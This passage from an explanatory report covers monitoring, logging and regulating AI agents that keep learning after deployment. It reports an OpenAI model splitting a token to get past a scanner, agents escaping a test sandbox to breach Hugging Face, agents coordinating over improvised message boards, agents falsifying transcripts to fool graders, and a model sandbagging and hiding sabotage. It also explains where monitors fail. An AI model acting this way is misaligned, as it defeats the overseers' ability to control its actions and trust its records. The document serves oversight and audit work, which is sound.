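The theorem describes what happens in the limit of unlimited experience, which the agent can take very long to approach. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often, so interruptions can't be perfectly reliable from the start. In one scheme that meets this requirement, on the $n$th visit to a situation, an interruption fails with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, so both happen together with probability $1/n$. If the person wants to interrupt on every visit, the expected number of times the agent explores without being interrupted is therefore $1 + \tfrac12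 + \tfrac13 + \dots$. This sum grows without limit, as the proof requires, but reaches only about 14 after a million visits.

The result for Q-learning and Sarsa also assumes that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can recognise each one and reach it from any other, and that interruptions depend only on the current situation. A refund agent that runs on a language model and learns from notes doesn't meet these conditions, because its conversations rarely repeat exactly and it doesn't keep a table of values.

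How the software records an interruption also matters. Q-learning ignores interruptions only if the record lists "return to the warehouse" as the action taken. If the record says that the robot tried to fetch a box and got nothing, Q-learning will lower its estimate for fetching boxes. The refund agent could easily make the equivalent mistake by writing in its memory: "Asked the clerk about a 60-euro refund. She refused, and the customer gave a low rating." From a few such notes, it might learn to offer 49 euros and avoid asking her.

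Learning nothing from interruptions isn't ideal either. A safely interruptible robot keeps going out in the rain, and somebody has to fetch it each time. If the clerk refuses a refund because the kettle in the photograph isn't cracked, the shop would like the agent to learn from that. The clerk can submit her reason as a proposed note for an update check, while the software keeps the refusal itself and the angry customer's rating out of the agent's memory.

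## What can monitoring and logging show, and when?

The kitchen shop may decide that checking every update or holding every payment is impractical. It can still watch the agent at work (monitoring) and keep records of what happens (logging). Monitoring is useful if it reveals a bad lesson early enough for someone to step in. Logging helps afterwards, as it did when Shao and colleagues searched their service agent's logs to find out why it had become unsafe at about round 60.

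### Five things to watch

The shop can watch what goes into the agent, what happens inside it, what it writes about its reasons, what it does, and what comes of it. These reveal a bad lesson at different times:

| What the shop watches | When a bad lesson could first show | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as photographs and ratings | Before the agent learns it | The experience looks harmless |
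| Internal structure, meaning the activity inside the network | After the update, before any action | Nobody has a reliable method yet |
| Stated reasoning | Just before the action | The agent doesn't mention the lesson |
| Actions, such as refunds | During the action | Each refund looks ordinary |
| Outcomes, such as losses and complaints | Days or months later | The people who gain don't complain |

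Input monitoring could stop the kettle lesson at the start if software noticed that three accounts had sent the same photograph. It would not have helped with the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied, because they became less safe after learning from ordinary tasks. Outcomes are the best evidence of harm, but by the time the shop's books show a loss, the agent may have acted on the lesson hundreds of times.

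Partnership on AI uses the term "real-time failure detection" for software that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anything unusual, and either stops the agent or calls a person. It recommends several layers of such controls, because no single one catches everything. It lists memory that lasts across sessions among the features that make monitoring more necessary, so an agent that learns from notes needs more monitoring than a fixed one. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures.

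### Watching a whole run

A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it. OpenAI concludes that a model that works for long enough can learn the blind spots of an approval system.

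The company paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Because the pause holds back the model's next actions, the monitor also works as an action check.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. The post gives no detection rate, and replaying known failures can't show how well the monitor would handle a new one. OpenAI restored limited access and reported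 no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it. Reading it adds little when the lesson is in the agent's memory, since the shop can read the memory directly. But when the lesson is in the weights, the reasoning may be the only readable sign of it before the agent acts. If a retrained refund agent writes "customers rate refunds highest, so pay her", a monitor can hold the payment.

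An agent's written reasoning may not reveal what it is doing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's account of its reasoning need not be true. In practice, models' reasoning has often been surprisingly revealing. For example, OpenAI's long-running model wrote in its reasoning that it was splitting the token to get past the scanner. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile".

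OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, its official safety documentation, as saying that the decline appears across most lengths of output. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% on this ability compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast.

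Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, and it sometimes concealed sabotage. Testers had told it to evade monitoring in most of these tests, so the results don't show that it does this in normal use. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning.

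OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This would suggest better behaviour if the monitor works as well on Astra as it did on Sol. But if the monitor relies on written reasoning, it may have missed some misbehaviour by Astra that it would have caught in Sol.

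Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment, which takes significant computing power, and says its findings show a need for auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

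### Distance from the tested version

A monitor can also measure how far an agent has drifted from the version that testers approved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on this drift, but its post doesn't specify how to measure it.

Comparing weights is a poor way to do it. The kettle note changes no weights at all, while a small change to the weights can affect behaviour on many subjects. It is better to compare what the two versions do. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that the testers approved and $\pi_k$ the policy after $k$ updates. In situation $s$, the distance between them is

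$$D_k(s) = \tfrac12 \sum_a \big|\pi_k(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\big|$$

$D_k(s)$ ranges from 0, for identical behaviour, to 1, for no overlap. The chance of any particular action in situation $s$ can't have changed by more than $D_k(s)$.

In the earlier example, the kettle note raised the rate of refunds before return from 5% to 73%. If the agent's only alternative is to ask for the kettle first, the rate of asking fell from 95% to 27%, and the distance is ½ × (0.68 + 0.68) = 0.68. That exceeds a limit of 0.1 and would trigger a new test. But if kettle complaints make up one conversation in 100 and nothing else has changed, the average distance over all conversations is only 0.0068, well within the limit. The shop therefore has to check the largest distance as well as the average, and its test cases have to include a cracked kettle.

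The distance also grows when the agent learns something it should. If the shop changes its returns policy, an agent that follows the new rule will drift a long way from the tested version. Exceeding a drift limit is therefore a reason to test the agent again, but it isn't evidence that something has gone wrong.

It matters which version the shop compares with. In their survey of humanoid robots, Nguyen and colleagues write the aim of a robot that keeps changing, in slightly simplified notation, as maximising

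$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \big(u_k - \rho_1 D(s_k, s_{k+1}) - \rho_2 R(s_k, s_{k+1})\big)\right], \qquad s_k \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } k$$

Here $s_k$ is the robot's whole state after $k$ updates, and $u_k$ is the useful work it does there. $D$ is now the penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify, $R$ is the penalty for losing old skills, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ weight the two penalties. Both penalties compare one version with the next, so a robot could incur very small penalties for each of 1,000 small steps and end up far from where it started. Only the condition on the right, that every version must stay within a safe region $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$, limits where it can end up. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to follow the robot's whole path, including how often its safety gets worse, instead of testing one version. They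 found no standard benchmark for doing so.

### Checking the mechanisms inside

The Oxford post calls the hoped-for check on refusal mechanisms "differential interpretability" (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network). The post compares this check, which remains a research aim, to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine rebuilds itself.

A simple check might work as follows. Before release, researchers find a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity that is strong when the model receives a request it ought to refuse. If $h_k(x)$ is the activity that request $x$ produces after $k$ updates, they can compute

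$$m_k = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\big(v \cdot h_k(x)\big) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{harmless}}\big(v \cdot h_k(x)\big)$$

If $m_k$ falls towards zero, the direction no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. $m_k$ might fall while the model still refuses most requests in a behavioural test. A program could compute $m_k$ after every batch of updates.

An update might move the refusal mechanism to a different direction, and the check would then show a loss even though the model still refuses. More worryingly, the direction might respond as before while later layers stop using it. The persona-direction experiment described earlier is a reason for caution, because the network learned the bad behaviour even when researchers removed those directions from the training steps.

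A check on the weights alone would also miss anything an agent learns through notes. The refusal mechanism could be undamaged but fail to respond when certain memories are in the context, so researchers would have to run the check with the agent's current memory loaded.

### How long an alarm takes

Most monitoring today tracks actions and outcomes, so it can detect a change only after some harm has occurred. The amount of harm depends on how quickly the evidence builds up. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem, in which an auditor continually estimates the risk that a deployed system is breaking a stated requirement.

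A standard tool for detecting a change of this sort is the cumulative-sum test. Suppose that 1% of the refund agent's actions are normally unsafe, and the shop wants to know if the rate rises to 5%. A reviewer labels each action as safe or unsafe, and software keeps a running score:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + z_n)$$

The score starts at zero, and $z_n$ is the evidence from the $n$th reviewed action. It is the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at a 5% rate than at a 1% rate:

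- An unsafe action adds ln(0.05/0.01) = ln 5 ≈ 1.609.
- A safe action adds ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ −0.041.

The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln 1000 ≈ 6.91, which means the recent results are at least 1,000 times as likely at the higher rate as at the normal one. Five unsafe actions among 32 can be enough to trigger it. While the rate stays at 1%, the score loses 0.025 per action on average and keeps returning to zero. This threshold guarantees an average of at least 1,000 reviewed actions between false alarms, and with these rates the actual average is much higher.

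When the rate rises to 5%, the average change per reviewed action becomes

$$0.05 \times 1.609 - 0.95 \times 0.041 \approx 0.0413$$

The score therefore reaches the threshold after about 6.91/0.0413 ≈ 167 reviewed actions, about eight of them unsafe. The division slightly overstates the wait because the score can't fall below zero.

If the shop reviews only one action in 100, the test still needs about 170 reviewed actions, so the agent will take about 17,000 actions before the alarm is raised, around 850 of them unsafe. A single shop with 20 conversations a day, and one action in each, would wait more than two years for the alarm, compared with about nine days if it reviewed every action. A chain of 1,000 shops with a shared memory would get the alarm within a day, but by then about 850 customers would have received a wrong refund or message.

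The test can also miss increases that stay below the rate it is designed to detect. When the unsafe rate is under about 2.5%, the score falls on average, so a rise from 1% to 2% may go unnoticed for a very long time. The kettle lesson could easily cause a rise this small. If kettles make up one conversation in 100, and the note makes 68 more of every 100 kettle cases unsafe, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.68%. A separate score for kettle complaints would reach the threshold after about seven of them, but the shop would have to run such a score for every product, and each extra test adds more false alarms.

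This assumes that the reviewer can label an action correctly and at once. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that in deployed systems the correct label often arrives late or never. If the shop discovers fake photographs only at the end of the month, the wait grows by a month of refunds. People may also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found the program unfair to Black defendants because of its false alarms, while the program's developer defended it using a different definition of fairness.

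### Alarms that didn't stop the agents

An alarm is useful only if someone with the authority to act understands what it means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

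Monitoring had picked up signs of trouble weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. In its technical report, OpenAI says that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using an internal software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. It took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI connected its agents with the breach only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to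 notice warnings and to act on them.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of reasoning and changed who has to respond. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The important change is that uncertainty should now lead to a pause, whereas in June it allowed the evaluation to continue. The company also says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it makes that claim in hindsight, about a monitor it improved after studying the incident.

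### Action logs and update logs

When monitoring fails, the shop has to work out what happened from its records. An action log records what the agent did, such as each refund with its amount and customer, while an update log records how the agent changed. The Oxford post proposes that regulators require detailed logs of what a model learns from deployment, so that people can later analyse how its behaviour changed.

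To reconstruct how a lesson led to an action, the shop needs records of:

- the version of the weights and standing instructions in use;
- every memory entry that the agent wrote, changed or deleted, and the entries it retrieved before each action;
- the experience and feedback behind each change;
- the tools available to the agent, and their versions;
- the agent's permissions at the time;
- who or what approved each update and each action;
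- the time of every event.

Suppose a manager at the kitchen shop discovers that the agent refunded 35 euros for a kettle that was never cracked. The customer also kept the kettle.

With only an action log, she can see the payment, the conversation and perhaps the agent's stated reason, "cracked lid". She opens the agent's memory, but an overnight process has merged the kettle note into a vaguer entry about being generous with obvious defects. She can delete that entry, but she can't tell when the agent began giving refunds without requiring a return, what it learned this from, or which other refunds to examine.

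With both logs, she can follow the refund back to its lesson:

1. The record of the refund lists the memory entries that the agent had retrieved, including note 118, "Refund cracked kettles at once".
2. The update log shows that the agent wrote note 118 at 9:12 that morning. Nobody approved it, because the memory was set to update automatically.
3. The entry gives its sources, which are three conversations in which a colleague waived the return and the customer gave a high rating.
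4. All three conversations contain the same photograph, and the three accounts share a delivery address.

She can then search the logs for other uses of note 118. The agent retrieved it before 41 other refunds, and the overnight process used it to write the vaguer entry. She now knows what to delete and which payments to review.

The trail shows that the agent retrieved the note, but not that the note caused this refund. In the earlier example, the agent immediately refunded 90% of kettle complaints when it had retrieved the note and 5% when it hadn't. So of every 90 immediate refunds made with the note, about 85 were due to it and about five would have happened anyway. To investigate a particular refund, the manager can rerun the conversation 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The reruns need the same weights, instructions, tools and memory, so the log has to include them. Even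 then, the reruns may not match the original. OpenAI notes that its replays didn't always produce the original behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because it couldn't rebuild the surroundings exactly.

### Why a record of changed weights isn't enough

If the agent learns through its weights, the shop can save every version and restore any of them exactly. Saving them doesn't tell anyone what the agent learned. In a simple form of training, one update from $n$ conversations is

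$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L_i(\theta_k)$$

where $\nabla L_i$ is the direction of change that conversation $i$ calls for, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each weight changes by a single number, which is the total of the contributions from all $n$ conversations. It is like a till receipt that shows only the sum. Subtracting one version from the next produces billions of such totals, and none of them corresponds to "kettles".

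A useful log of weight updates must contain the conversations and scores that produced each change. An engineer who suspects three accounts can then repeat the training without their conversations and compare how the two versions of the model handle a kettle complaint, which takes one extra training run. If the update used 10,000 conversations and nobody suspects any in particular, testing each one this way would take 10,000 runs.

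This matters for serious incidents as well as refunds. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to find out whether an agent's misbehaviour can be traced to training runs that rewarded it. Nobody can trace it if the developer kept the weights but discarded the training records.

### What the Hugging Face records showed

The July incident produced unusually full records. OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine them. Over six days at OpenAI, the three studied the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

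METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by their reasoning, the agents seemed to want information about how the test's automatic scorer worked more than they wanted the answers, a motive that their actions alone would not have shown. OpenAI's analysis helps explain why they persisted. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

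Neither report describes any change to the agents' weights during the July tests. However, the agents shared information through messages that persisted in a shared store, and agents that read them changed what they did next. This counts as learning in the wider sense.

The weights had changed earlier, during training. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training runs and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing their surroundings or communicating through improvised channels, which reinforced both habits. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents probed more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms rose sharply, so a monitor that only counted messages would have missed this increase.

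These events suggest that it matters where a system stores what it learns. OpenAI took the first message board offline on 5 July. Three days later, agents whose model had trained while that board existed set up another one by a different method. Deleting the first board had removed the messages but not the tendency to create such a board, and OpenAI thinks that training probably made the idea more obvious to the agents. This part of the account comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover the effect of training.

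### Records that an agent can falsify

Some of the agents tried to alter their transcripts, which they wrongly believed the scorer would check for signs of cheating. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data were clearly interested in doing this, and that about 7% had succeeded in parts of their transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it can't rule out better-hidden ones.

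METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

A common protection for logs is a chain of fingerprints. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. Each new entry's code also depends on the code before it:

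$$c_n = \operatorname{hash}(c_{n-1}, \text{entry}_n)$$

If someone alters entry 50, its code and every later code no longer match. As long as the shop keeps a recent code somewhere the agent can't reach, it can detect any change to earlier entries. But the chain of codes would not have exposed the false commands, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

The remedy is to record events somewhere the agent doesn't control. The shop's payment provider has a record of how much money left the account, whatever the agent reports. Similarly, the memory software should write the update log, since an agent that writes both its notes and their history could leave something out. Independent records also helped OpenAI recognise its part in the July incident. Login credentials among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face found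 the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

### Too much to read and too private to share

The main difficulty for METR's investigators was reading the transcripts, not storing them. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only a million tokens long, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would have needed about 72,000 hours, or 36 working years, to read them all.

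The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a graph. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, although they noticed no instance of this. Vadlamani and colleagues ask the more general question of who audits an AI auditor.

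The records also had gaps. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They never learned why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

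A fuller log would close such gaps, but it would also collect more about people who had no part in designing the agent. The kitchen shop's update log contains customers' complaints, photographs and addresses, and the shop might keep them long after it has settled the complaints. It could instead store only a reference to each conversation and delete the conversation after a year. After that, someone investigating a bad refund could trace it to note 118 but could not discover the shared photograph. Yet the log can also protect privacy. If a customer asks the shop to delete her data, the log is the best way to find the notes the agent based on her case.

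Companies also withhold records to protect their own secrets. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty word for word. Vadlamani and colleagues say that a company's own staff can usually see everything, regulators and trusted auditors can see part of it, and outside researchers and users can see only inputs and outputs. A consumer group that sent test complaints to the refund agent could discover that the agent had started giving immediate refunds for cracked kettles, but the group could not find note 118.

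## What do laws and regulators require of systems that keep learning?

A law can require checks on changes to the system, checks on its actions, or monitoring and records that let somebody step in later. Product-safety laws mostly require checks before sale, which works for products such as kettles that don't change afterward. For a system that learns in use, a regulator also has to decide how much the system can change and still be covered by the original approval.

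### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to what a system is for. Most apply only to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or serve as safety components of products such as medical devices. In the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

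The AI Act's current wording, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition covers fixed systems as well as learning ones. Learning doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes "adaptiveness" to include accumulated memories, which is close to the wider sense of learning used here.

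The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the preamble of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national assessment bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

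Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment. The definition of that term combines two conditions:

$$\text{substantial} = \text{unplanned} \land (\text{compliance affected} \lor \text{purpose changed})$$

A change is unplanned if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. The term "substantial modification" also helps decide when older systems come under the rules. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the Act's preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification.

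Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed them. The Act's main check on updates therefore takes place before the system has learned anything in use. That check covers a range of possible changes, and individual updates within the range need no further approval.

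Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can choose how wide to make the range. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes this paper.) A wide range avoids new assessments later, but the provider has to show that everything within it complies. That is difficult when nobody can say how much a single note might change an agent's behaviour.

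Other articles add checks once the system is in use:

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must automatically record events throughout its life, including those that help to identify a substantial modification | Logging |
| 14 | People must be able to understand and monitor the system, override its output and stop it | Monitoring and action check |
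| 15 | In a system that continues to learn, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation | Design before release |
| 19 and 26 | The provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Logging |
| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Monitoring |

Article 15 addresses what the Act calls feedback loops. For example, suppose a lending system wrongly learns to refuse loans to people from one district. Because it no longer lends to them, it receives no repayment records that could show they would have repaid, so the error goes uncorrected.

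Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an action afterwards isn't enough when it is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In such cases, somebody must be able to intervene before the action takes effect.

The logging duty is of limited help with learning. Article 12 covers events and doesn't explicitly require a record of every lesson and its source. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, since a harmful note can stay in an agent's memory for much longer.

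*Recital 155* of the EU AI Act describes monitoring after sale as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. The provider has this duty but may be far from where the learning happens, so the Act also requires deployers to monitor the system and tell the provider about risks.

### Would the refund agent be high-risk?

The kitchen shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents that process refunds under the Act's transparency rules, which mainly require telling customers they are dealing with an AI system. Data-protection law also applies. The agent would become high-risk if its work fed into credit or insurance decisions. Checking customers for fraud would not normally make it high-risk, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

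None of the duties in the table would therefore stop the self-updating agent from acting on its kettle note, and the shop may legally decide whether to let it.

But suppose the shop also lets the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments. The agent now assesses creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. If the vendor sold it only for handling refunds, the shop has changed its purpose and takes on the duties of a provider. Dividing the work among several agents might not help. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose.

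The Act would then affect the three designs differently, once its high-risk duties apply:

- **Fixed.** The agent's own experience can't modify it. Staff may still make a substantial modification if they rewrite its instructions about credit.
- **Reviewed.** The supervisor's approval doesn't settle the legal question. A note that customers in one district pay late could make the agent's decisions discriminatory. If the initial assessment didn't foresee such notes, adding this one could be a substantial modification, and the shop could become the provider of the modified system.
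- **Self-updating.** The same note takes effect before anyone can ask whether it is substantial. The Act doesn't prohibit this design, but the provider must have determined and assessed the possible changes. For example, the software might let notes affect the order of the agent's questions but never its credit decisions. A statement that the agent "will learn from experience" would hardly be enough.

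Schnurr's suggested list of changes that can affect compliance includes changes to human oversight. If a shop switches its agent's memory from review to automatic, the switch itself might therefore count as a substantial modification, even before the agent writes any new notes.

### When does learning become a substantial modification?

Nannini and colleagues give the most detailed answer for agents. They don't count it as a substantial modification when an agent chooses among documented tools, uses context within a session or retrieves documents, provided that the initial assessment covered this behaviour. Learning that changes the weights may count as one if the assessment did not cover it. The hardest case is gradual, unplanned change, as when memories accumulate across sessions and alter what an agent does.

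This case is hard because the Act takes its idea of modification from older product law, where a modification is an event, such as installing new software. A hundred notes may together make an agent non-compliant even though no single note does, so it is unclear which note was the modification or when the provider should have ordered a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues recommend taking regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and rules, and reassessing the agent when drift exceeds set limits.

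They conclude that a provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its drift is untraceable. The reasoning is persuasive, since a provider who can't tell whether an agent is still within its assessed limits can't show that it complies. They call this "the current legal position", but the high-risk duties did not apply when they wrote in April 2026 and now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Their analysis is also an interpretation by specialists, and the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were still pending when Schnurr wrote in June.

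Schnurr describes a hospital where one program gives each patient a risk score before surgery, and other companies' programs use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarms on the ward. The first company recalibrates its program under a plan approved in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm program was tested with the old scores and may now work worse, although nobody has changed it. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so it is unclear who should test them together.

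Another threshold concerns general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build agents. Nannini and colleagues report that, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. This measure poorly suits an agent that learns by writing notes, because writing notes involves no training and brings the agent no closer to the threshold, however much its behaviour changes.

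In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn more broadly that continual learning would weaken any rules that rely mostly on testing models before release. They suggest monitoring after release as one remedy, but add that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

### Medicine: approving the plan for a change

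The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific procedure for planned changes. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

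The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. A description of the modifications. It lists the specific changes, and states whether software will make them automatically and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to local conditions.
2. A modification protocol. It sets out which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests each change must pass, and how updates will reach users.
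3. An impact assessment. It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, by itself and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a program looks for skin cancer in photographs from two types of camera. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to add a third type by retraining the program on 5,000 new images. The new version would have to find at least 95% of the cancers in a separate test set, and do no worse than the old version on photographs from the first two types. If it failed either test, the manufacturer would keep the old version. The plan would not cover retraining the program to detect a different disease.

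The FDA approves in advance how updates will be checked, and the manufacturer carries out the checks. This is stricter than approving a general description of what a system may learn, because the plan has to include the tests and the pass marks. Under the guidance, the plan should cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, which would exclude an open-ended learner like the self-updating refund agent. Chakraborty objects that the guidance doesn't specify how to measure safety over time.

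A plan can cover automatic changes, so the procedure doesn't rule out a device that learns in use. It is harder to establish whether the FDA has authorised such a device. In 2019, when it first proposed the approach for AI, the agency noted that the AI devices it had authorised typically had "locked" algorithms. Its public list of AI devices doesn't record whether a device learns in use. An authorised plan doesn't show that a device does so either, because the manufacturer may do all the retraining on its own computers and distribute fixed versions, as in the skin-cancer example.

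### Aviation: freezing the model before approval

The AI Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The guidance covers only offline learning, in which engineers finish training a model and freeze it before the aircraft enters service. In November 2025, EASA opened for comment its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, which builds on that guidance.

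An airline can still collect data in flight to train a later version, which needs its own approval. The guidance provides no way to approve a model that changes its weights during the flight. NASA's F-15, whose networks learned while it flew, was a research aircraft with test pilots and an independent limiter.

Under EASA's approach, the test results still apply to the model in the aircraft, but the aircraft loses the benefit NASA was looking for. A frozen controller can cope with a jammed tail surface only if its designers prepared it for that kind of damage.

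### Weapons: testing again after a change

The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, later changes require new verification and testing, as necessary, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for and test new operating states, meaning new conditions that the software can enter. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites machine learning as an example of what can cause such changes.

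The directive therefore requires a check after each relevant change and, unlike the AI Act, doesn't exempt planned learning. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, a drone that altered its own target recognition during a flight would need new tests before its next mission. This makes rapid learning in combat hard to reconcile with the directive. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this doesn't mean a person must approve every attack.

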